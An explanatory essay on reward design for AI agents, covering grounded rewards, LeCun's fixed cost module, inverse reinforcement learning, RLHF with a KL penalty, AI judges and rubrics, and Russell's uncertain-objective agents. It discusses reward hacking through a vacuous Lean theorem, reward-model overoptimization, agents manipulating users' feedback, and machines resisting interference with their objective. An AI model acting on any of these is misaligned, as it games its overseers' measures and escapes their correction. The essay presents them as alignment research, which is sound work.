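In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for grounded rewards, which measure what happens after an agent acts. They object to having experts judge the agent's actions before anyone has seen the consequences. An agent trained on such judgments, they argue, cannot discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. A person can give a grounded reward for a cake recipe after eating the cake, but not after only reading the recipe. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide measurements for an agent working on climate change.

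"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that the earlier successes of reinforcement learning came mostly from closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, such as Go, and that real life offers many signals and no obvious way to choose among them. It proposes letting a neural network choose. Given a goal such as "improve my fitness," the network combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust the combination.

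As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reward starts as thousands of steps per day plus hours of sleep. A hard program leads to 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 19, and a gentler one leads to 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for a reward of 17. The agent recommends the hard program, and the exhausted user reports low satisfaction. The network then doubles the weight on sleep. The reward is now 14 + 10 = 24 for the hard program and 9 + 16 = 25 for the gentler one, so the agent recommends the gentler one.

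The reward that the agent maximizes from day to day can change, but the rule for adjusting it is always to choose the combination of signals that leads to higher reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton note that one can regard this human feedback as the agent's single overall objective and the changing combination as a means to it. The arrangement resembles the layered learning systems of Buchanan and colleagues, in which an upper layer revises the standard of the layer below. The designer still fixes a standard, but that standard is now to satisfy the user rather than to increase steps and sleep.

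Letting human feedback change an agent's reward gives the designer a way to correct mistakes. Silver and Sutton discuss the thought experiment of an agent that turns everything into paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They also say that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. The correction works only if users notice the harm and report it in time. A user who is delighted with an exercise program that is slowly damaging their knees will still give it good feedback, and an agent that can affect users' moods can affect their reports without improving their health.

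Both men have since started companies. Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen and started Oak Lab. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Their argument is about an agent's knowledge of the world and doesn't address whether the standard also needs continual updating.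 Games offer little guidance on that question because the rules of Go stay the same however well anyone plays.

### LeCun's built-in cost

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which part of the standard can never change. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a world model that predicts what will happen and an actor that proposes sequences of actions. A cost module rates the predictions with a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low.

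LeCun's cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of built-in rules of behavior. The trainable critic is a learned value function that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. This division is close to Barto's pairing of a fixed critic with an adaptive one. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic's predictions to emotions such as fear.

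Suppose a taxi built this way approaches a red light. Its world model predicts no discomfort in the next second if it keeps its speed, so the immediate cost is 0, but the critic predicts a later cost of 6 because cars are crossing ahead. Braking has an immediate cost of 1 and a predicted later cost of 0.5. The taxi can compare the totals, 6 and 1.5, and brake without first having to run the light. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, see this as a difference from reinforcement learning, because the agent has the cost function and can calculate the cost of an imagined future, whereas a reinforcement learner has to act and see what reward it gets.

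LeCun makes the intrinsic cost unchangeable, both by learning and from outside, to keep the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. This is stricter than the textbook, whose reasoning leaves people free to revise the standard. LeCun's rule would stop an intruder from rewriting the cost, but it would also stop a designer from correcting a mistake in an agent already in use.

The critic is the flexible part of the design, and Dawid and LeCun say that changes in it represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. But the critic alone does not seem enough, because an accurate critic predicts only the intrinsic cost. If pushing into a queue never leads to built-in discomfort, the critic should learn to predict a cost of 0 for it, whatever the local norms are. The agent would respect the norm only if the designer had built in something like discomfort at other people's disapproval.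 In LeCun (2022), a set of lecture slides, the trainable part can also hold subgoals for particular tasks, but these too are supposed to serve the intrinsic cost. The design therefore depends heavily on what the designer builds in at the start.

### Why the agent's reward may differ from the standard

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied what reward function a designer should build into an agent. The obvious answer is one that rewards exactly what the designer wants. They tested this with simulated animals, using a reward function to drive each animal's learning and a separate, fixed measure of fitness, representing the designer's standard, to evaluate its whole life.

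The first experiment used a grid of 36 squares, with walls dividing it into four areas. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one simulated world to the next. An animal gained 1 point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry. Eating satisfied its hunger for one step. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. After drinking, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. To do well, it had to keep moving between the two corners.

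Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the average fitness of animals that learned from them over lives of up to 75,000 steps. The most direct reward, positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward function gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
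| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An animal spends most of its life hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the animal is also thirsty, although thirst is not part of the measure of fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one penalized thirst in this way. But when the penalty was large, the animals kept themselves well watered and ate too little.

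In the second experiment, food was inside two boxes. After opening a closed box, an animal had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than a closed one for a hungry animal. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes without benefit, but could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Animals that learned only from hunger still had to discover that boxes were worth opening.

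The advantage comes from the animals' limited lifetimes. Given unlimited time, their learning method would find the best behavior for whatever reward it received, so a direct reward for eating would be enough. A small penalty for thirst lets an animal learn immediately that thirst is bad, which it would otherwise have to infer from many failed attempts to eat.

These results support fixing the standard while treating the agent's reward as a teaching tool. The best agents were not maximizing the standard, but Singh and colleagues used it to pick the winning reward from the options they searched. The measure of fitness never changed, and the animals did not choose their own rewards. The experiments also show that this approach can demand a lot of a designer, who needs a measure reliable enough to judge thousands of simulated lives and a simulation close enough to the real world for the winning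 reward to work there.

### Tasks that a program can check

A fixed standard works best when a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Developers now train language models on many such tasks in mathematics and programming, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each round, the model writes several answers to a problem. A verifier scores the answers, normally without checking the reasoning that led to them, and the training algorithm makes the above-average answers more likely.

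A simplified calculation shows when this teaches the model something. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a single adjustable number. Each answer then raises x, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If each round adds 3.2 × p(1 − p) to x, a model that starts at 25% rises to about 38%, 56% and 74% in three rounds, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 1.1%.

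An agent can learn almost nothing from a fixed standard, even a correct one, if it hardly ever meets it. Developers therefore choose problems of suitable difficulty and start with a model that has already learned from human work. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. It then generated a hundred million more, according to Silver and Sutton, by working with a program that checks proofs. They also quote the Chinese company DeepSeek, which says of its language model DeepSeek-R1 that, instead of teaching it how to solve problems, "we simply provide it with the right incentives." Advocates of a fixed standard have the same division of labor in mind, in which the designer sets the standard and the agent learns how to meet it.

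AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean comes close to an ideal critic because it applies the same rules to every proof, including proofs that no human would have thought of, and a persuasive style does not affect the result. Tests on code are usually weaker, since a program can pass all of them and still fail at its intended task.

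Even with Lean, somebody has to write the statement the agent must prove. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about whole numbers between 5 and 7 but mistypes the condition as "less than 5 and greater than 7." No number satisfies this, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it a few lines long. An agent rewarded for accepted proofs would earn full reward without proving anything the mathematician cares about. Bowling and colleagues published a Lean version of their theorem about rewards, which has a similar limit. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the five conditions, but not that a taxi company's goals satisfy them.

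Much of what people ask of a language model has no verifier. A program can count the words in a letter of condolence, but it has no definition of tact to check the letter against. For such requests, developers usually build the standard from people's judgments.

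## The case for learning the standard first and then optimizing it

Many people who could not define tact could still pick the more tactful of two condolence letters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to use this ability. People judge behavior, a learning algorithm turns their judgments into a reward function, and an agent learns to maximize that reward.

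The proposal assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that programs already learn from labeled pictures to tell cats from dogs, without a formal definition of a cat. The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They concede that this can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. If the agent must also explain its answer, judging usually becomes easier again.

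### Inferring a reward from behavior

In the earliest work in this tradition, people demonstrated tasks instead of judging them. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of finding an agent's unknown reward function from its observed behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns it.

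One motivation for learning the reward function first, as the online forum LessWrong explains, was that humans and animals have none that an observer can read directly. Another was to teach machines by example. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports Russell's argument that a reward function carries over to new situations better than a copy of someone's behavior does. For example, if roadworks close a street, a taxi that has learned that the driver wants to arrive quickly without shaking the passengers can plan another route, while one that has only memorized the driver's turns is stuck. In one application in the survey, a program learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and a remote-controlled helicopter used the resulting reward to learn advanced maneuvers.

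In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) developed three methods for inferring a reward function from behavior and described the main difficulty, that many reward functions explain the same behavior. Suppose a driver always crosses a river by the bridge instead of the tunnel. A reward of 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel would explain this, but so would a reward of 0 for everything, because the bridge would then be as good a choice as any. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

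Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This eliminates the all-zero reward, whose margin is 0. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts a later objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so the demonstrator's behavior should not have to beat every alternative. Later methods assume only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. One such method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test set of Pittsburgh taxi trips. Google Maps has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24% on its own measure.

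A reward can also predict behavior perfectly without capturing the reason for it. Suppose the driver takes the bridge on 90% of trips and the tunnel on 10%, and that the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Rewards of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for the bridge and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the tunnel then reproduce these frequencies exactly. But perhaps the driver only wants to arrive early and takes the bridge because it is usually faster. When an accident blocks the bridge, the driver will switch to the tunnel, while an agent with the learned reward will still choose the bridge 90% of the time.

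*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such ambiguity is often harmless if the agent works in the environment where it learned the reward, because the candidate rewards lead to the same best behavior. In a different environment, the learned reward may not help the agent choose well at all. More varied demonstrations can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. For the taxi, the demonstrations could include days when the bridge was blocked.

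Even then, the observer has to assume something about the driver's beliefs. A driver who takes the bridge may like bridges, or may wrongly think the bridge is faster. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that avoided this problem by assuming that every server wants to win the game. This assumption let the researchers infer what the servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions. A designer who wants to infer the reward instead usually has to assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate.

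### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations also require somebody who can perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human one. People may be unable to steer such a robot through a backflip, but they can recognize a good backflip. The agent can also become better at the task than the judge, because the judge only evaluates results and the agent works out which movements produced them.

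Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two pieces of behavior, because they found that people compare more consistently than they give scores. Learning from comparisons works as follows:

1. The agent produces two pieces of behavior, A and B.
2. A person says which is better.
3. The reward model gives A and B a score each, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the person prefers A.
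4. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choice more probable.

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. If rA and rB are the two scores, then

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

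Suppose two letters both start with a score of 0. After each comparison, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the probability the model had given to the opposite result. A reader prefers letter A. The model had given B a 50% chance, so the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the model now gives A a 73% chance of winning the next comparison. A second reader also prefers A. The model had given B only a 27% chance, so the scores move by 0.27, to 0.77 and −0.77, and A's chance rises to 82%. If a third reader prefers B, both scores move by 0.82 and end up almost level. In practice, developers use much smaller steps and thousands of different pairs. Because the reward model is a neural network, each comparison also changes its scores for similar letters that nobody has compared.

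The formula assumes that gaps add up. If readers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, and the model predicts that readers will prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model can therefore predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made, but its predictions will be wrong if readers value different things in different pairs.

Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction as 3 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to average 0. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can rule out a reward of zero everywhere. That reward predicts a 50% chance of choosing either option in every pair, which is a poor prediction if people choose A nine times out of ten.

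People's mistakes can make comparisons more informative. Suppose a smooth trip is worth 3, a violent trip 2 and a canceled trip 0. Judges who never made mistakes would rank them in that order, but they would give the same ranking if the violent trip were worth only 1. The difference matters when the taxi must choose between a violent trip and an even chance of a smooth trip or a cancellation. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than a violent trip worth 1 but worse than one worth 2. If judges make more mistakes when two options are close in value, as the formula assumes, how often they make mistakes indicates how far apart the options are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, such noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than perfect ones do. They caution that this result depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes.

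Real judges also make careless mistakes, even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. With that adjustment, the predicted chance that the judge picks the better option is 84% instead of 88% for a gap of 2, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and usually took three to five seconds to choose between them. The researchers used the true score for each task to measure the results, but the agent never saw it.

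On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that learned from the true reward. Human comparisons were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as artificial ones that the researchers generated from the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that typically leads to success, which would have given the agents earlier guidance. The thirst penalty helped the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues for much the same reason.

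Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each of which required 5,500 comparisons by human judges. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent did better than one trained in the same way on the game's own score, because the judges rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

No reward function existed for the backflip. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and from these a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, close to the roughly $25 they spent on computing for an Atari game.

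### Optimizing a language model against the reward model

Developers later applied the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a language model too, modified to output a single number instead of text.

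In the last step, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, the quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model being trained has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started as. For each answer the trained model writes, we divide that model's probability of writing it by the reference model's and take the logarithm. KL is the average of these logarithms. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

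Suppose a starting model writes a plain letter of condolence 90% of the time and a flowery one 10% of the time. The reward model gives plain letters 1 and flowery letters 3. With β = 1, the results are as follows:

| Share of flowery letters | Average reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the starting model) | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 45% | 1.90 | 0.41 | 1.49 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 |

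Without the penalty, the best policy would be to write only flowery letters, but with it the best share of flowery letters is 45%. A weaker penalty (β = 0.5) would raise that share to 86%, and a stronger one (β = 2) would lower it to 23%.

The penalty is there because the reward model may be wrong. It learned from comparisons between particular kinds of answers, and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the language model's answers from straying too far from the ones the reward model saw in training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says the penalty is meant to reduce overoptimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

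The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. It discourages the model from writing flowery letters even if readers love them, but if the reward model overrates flowery letters, 45% is still far too many.

Developers disagree about how much the KL penalty matters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports using a β of 0.001. Since KL was typically below 100, the penalty was usually less than 0.1, and a reward difference of that size changes a Bradley-Terry prediction only from 50% to about 52%. The paper says the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary." *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language model projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty.

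### AI judges and rubrics

Human comparisons are slow to collect at the scale of modern training, so developers also use language models as judges. Developers write principles, such as "prefer the answer that acknowledges uncertainty," and the judge applies them to pairs of answers. They can then train a reward model on the judge's choices, just as they would on human choices. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, introduced in 2022, used such principles to train a model to be less harmful.

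People can read and debate written principles, which is much harder with the numbers inside a reward model. But the principles are only part of the standard. Another part is how the judge interprets them, which it learned from its training data. For example, two judges could apply the same rule against flattery and disagree about whether "What a thoughtful question" breaks it.

A judge can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning. Lambert calls this generative reward modeling because the judge generates text rather than only a number, so it can write an analysis before giving a score. If an answer contains a program, for example, the judge can trace the program line by line, find that it skips the last item in a list, and lower the score. A reward model that outputs a score immediately can't work through the problem this way. Developers can also check the analysis, although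 a judge may write a sensible analysis and still give a score that doesn't follow from it.

Another approach is to break quality down into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every prompt has its own rubric. A rubric for a letter of condolence might give 0.2 for naming the person who died, 0.3 for offering specific help and 0.5 for not telling the reader how to grieve. A letter that met the first and last criteria but offered no specific help would earn 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* points out that a checkable mathematics problem is a special case in which the only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

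Rubrics are useful even when a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a verifier would overlook if the answer happened to be right. In one project it describes, combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions produced better results than using either alone. For questions with too many good answers to list, the QuRL system builds rubrics from web pages. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds that separate criteria make the feedback easier to interpret.

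Rubrics require someone to write down part of the standard, which learning from judgments was supposed to avoid. Still, listing what one letter needs is much easier than defining tact for every letter. The list may be incomplete, and a letter could meet all three criteria above and still be cold. A person comparing whole letters might notice the coldness, but the comparison wouldn't tell the developers which part of the letter caused it.

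### An estimated standard in a fixed role

A reward model replaces the textbook's fixed standard with an estimate of what people want. The standard is uncertain while people are teaching it, but developers usually treat it as fixed and known once optimization begins.

This step discards information about how reliable the estimate is. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors differed most, but the agent maximized the predictors' average. A movement scored 4, 4 and −2 would have the same average as one scored 2, 2 and 2. The agent would value the two equally, although the disagreement over the first suggests that it might be a serious mistake. Advocates of keeping the agent uncertain want it to take such disagreement into account when it acts.

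Leike and colleagues see advantages in separating the standard from the behavior. If a self-driving taxi drives badly, its developers can check whether the reward model rewards bad driving or the taxi has failed to learn the driving it rewards. They can also replace the learning algorithm with a better one without asking people to judge everything again.

Defenders of the method also reply that the reward model doesn't have to stay fixed for long. Developers can train the agent for a while, have people judge its new behavior, update the reward model and continue. Leike and colleagues propose training the agent and the reward model at the same time, with people giving feedback throughout.

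The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues support this reply. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people see the new behavior and correct the reward model.

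In the letters example, a second round could work the same way. After the first round, 45% of the letters are flowery, so people can compare many of them with plain ones. Suppose they prefer the plain letters 73% of the time. The updated reward model might then give plain letters a reward of 1 and flowery letters a reward of 0. With the same starting model and penalty, the best share of flowery letters falls from 45% to about 4%.

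People can correct bad behavior only after the agent has produced it and somebody has noticed it. The delay does little harm when the agent is drafting a letter, but it could do serious harm when the agent is driving a taxi on a public road. Some faults are also hard for people to see, such as an error deep in a long program. For these cases, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained in earlier rounds help people evaluate the next one. One agent might test the program while another looks for security holes, and a person would then judge their findings. People could then supervise work they couldn't evaluate alone, if the earlier agents had learned to report problems accurately.

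## The case for an agent that stays uncertain about its objective

When developers train a taxi against a reward model, they can correct a bad habit only after somebody notices the taxi doing it. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose an agent that stays uncertain about its objective even while it is driving. Such an agent has a reason to ask people what they want, watch their reactions, or hold back before doing something they may dislike.

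The worry behind the proposal goes back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that anyone using a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be certain that its purpose is the one they truly want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this warning and illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, with disastrous results. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) adds that people in stories who receive three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two.

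### Russell's argument

According to Russell, AI researchers applied to machines a definition of intelligence that suits people. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. Under the standard model, designers build machines that are intelligent in the same sense and then supply the objectives. Russell considers this a mistake, because it isn't rational for people to use machines that pursue a fixed objective if there is a significant chance that the objective differs from their own. He expects the mistake to matter more as machines become more capable, since a capable machine may act to prevent anyone from interfering with its objective.

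Russell also points to an inconsistency in how the field developed. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and they made probability theory their main tool for handling this uncertainty, but they kept assuming that the machine knew its objective perfectly. This assumption is harmless in puzzles and games, where people invent the objective along with the rules. But a system that recommends medical treatments starts each case without knowing what the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer prefer. By the same reasoning, a taxi that assigns a probability to ice on the road should also assign probabilities to what its passengers want.

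In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles for building machines on this basis:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

The first principle still gives the machine a fixed goal, but the machine has to find out what that goal refers to. It also means the machine should not adopt people's preferences as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from its owner's morning behavior that the owner wants coffee. The robot should help the owner get coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

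In the third principle, "behavior" includes people's choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions, as well as the things they make and the institutions they build. If a gardener has left a narrow strip of lawn unmown for years, a robot mower has some evidence that the strip matters, even though nobody has mentioned it. Russell expects a machine that is uncertain about the value of some feature of the world to leave that feature alone where it can.

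Russell treats the standard model as an extreme special case of the new one. The special case applies when people can specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. For example, a checkers program doesn't need to model uncertainty about whether its user wants to win by the rules.

### When uncertainty changes what an agent does

An agent that is uncertain about the objective still has to choose an action, and the usual way to do this is to average over the possibilities. Let θ (theta) stand for one possible version of the objective, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and R(a; θ) for the value of action a if that version is correct. The expected value of the action is

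value of a = sum over all θ of b(θ) × R(a; θ)

This calculation produces one number for each action. An agent given those numbers as a fixed, known reward function would choose the same action. Uncertainty about the objective therefore makes no difference to a choice if the agent will receive no further evidence about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for sequences of actions. Once a robot can learn nothing more about what the human wants, its best policy is to maximize the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

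The result changes when the agent can learn something before it acts. Suppose a taxi is deciding whether to sound its horn in a crowded street. With probability 0.6 the pedestrians would hate the noise, and sounding the horn is worth −10. With probability 0.4 they would welcome the warning, and it is worth +12. Silence is worth 0 either way. The average value of sounding the horn is

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 12 = −1.2

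so a taxi that cannot find out more should stay silent. Now suppose the taxi can ask, at a cost of 1. If the answer is yes, it sounds the horn and gains 12, and if the answer is no, it stays silent and gains 0. Asking first is worth

0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 0 − 1 = 3.8

which is much better than silence. A taxi with the averaged objective as its fixed reward would never ask. By its figures the horn is worth −1.2 whatever anyone says, so a question costs 1 and changes nothing.

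The value of an answer is the average result of choosing with the answer, minus the result of the best choice without it. Here that is 4.8 − 0 = 4.8, so the taxi should ask if asking would lower the result by less than 4.8. The value can never be negative in this calculation, because an agent that understands the answer correctly could always ignore it. It would be zero if the horn were worth either −10 or −2, because the taxi would stay silent under both versions of the objective and would have no reason to ask.

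Asking can be worthwhile even when answers are sometimes wrong. If pedestrians give the wrong answer one time in five, the taxi hears a correct yes with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a mistaken yes with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Asking and acting on the answer is then worth 0.32 × 12 − 0.12 × 10 − 1 = 1.64, which is less than with perfectly reliable answers but still better than not asking. If the answers were correct less than about 65% of the time, the taxi would do better not to ask.

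The same reasoning can be used to calculate what Christiano and colleagues' agent lost by keeping only the average of three reward predictors. Suppose each predictor is equally likely to be right, and the agent can ask a person about a movement before making it. If the movement turns out to be bad, the agent does nothing, for a value of 0. When the predictors score a movement 4, 4 and −2, asking raises the expected value from 2 to (4 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 2.67. When all three score it 2, asking doesn't change the expected value.

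Russell therefore sees the main difference between the two models as whether people keep giving machines information about their preferences while the machines are running. If that information stops, an uncertain agent that maximizes expected value becomes an ordinary optimizer of a fixed objective.

### The written reward as evidence

An agent can treat the reward function its designer writes as evidence about the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward may work well in those situations but provide no useful information about others.

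"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that encourages it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered and her reward does not penalize. If the robot optimizes the reward as written, it may drive straight in. If it also takes into account which terrain Alice had in mind, it can infer that the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

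The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior in the environment she has in mind. If w is a candidate for the reward Alice intended and v is the reward she wrote, then

P(w given v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w, v)) / Z(w)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(w) is the robot's prior belief in the candidate w. V(w, v) is how well the robot would score under w if it followed v in the environment Alice had in mind. Z(w) adds up exp(β × V) for all the rewards Alice could have written, so the formula measures how good a choice v was compared with the alternatives. β is how skilled a designer the robot takes Alice to be, and if it is 0, the robot learns nothing from what she wrote.

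Suppose the robot is unsure whether Alice likes or dislikes grass, and whether crossing a square of red terrain is worth +10 or −10 to her, with all four combinations equally likely. Alice could have written a reward that penalizes grass or one that favors it. In her training environment, the reward that matches her taste would score 2 by her true preferences, and the other would score 1. She penalized grass. With β = 2, someone who dislikes grass would do this with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88, and someone who likes grass would do it with probability 0.12. The robot's belief that Alice dislikes grass rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Its belief about red terrain stays at 0.5, because the training environment had none, so its value to Alice could not have affected which reward she wrote.

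Averaging causes trouble again when the robot uses this belief to choose a route. Suppose the shortest route is worth 5 before counting the one red square it crosses, and a detour is worth 4. The two possible values of the red square average 0, so a robot that averages them values the shortest route at 5 and takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is 5 − 10 = −5 for the shortest route and 4 for the detour, so this robot takes the detour.

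"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the terrain in the test maps. In one version, the robot could identify lava but had no reliable information about its value. In another, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design looked for a target that both sensors recognized. In both versions, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.

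In a harder test, the robot received 50 sensor readings for each square instead of the name of the terrain. The reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets, none of lava. The method still worked well when the reward depended directly on the readings. All the robots did worse when a classifier first assigned each square to one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target before the robot had checked whether the square was unusual.

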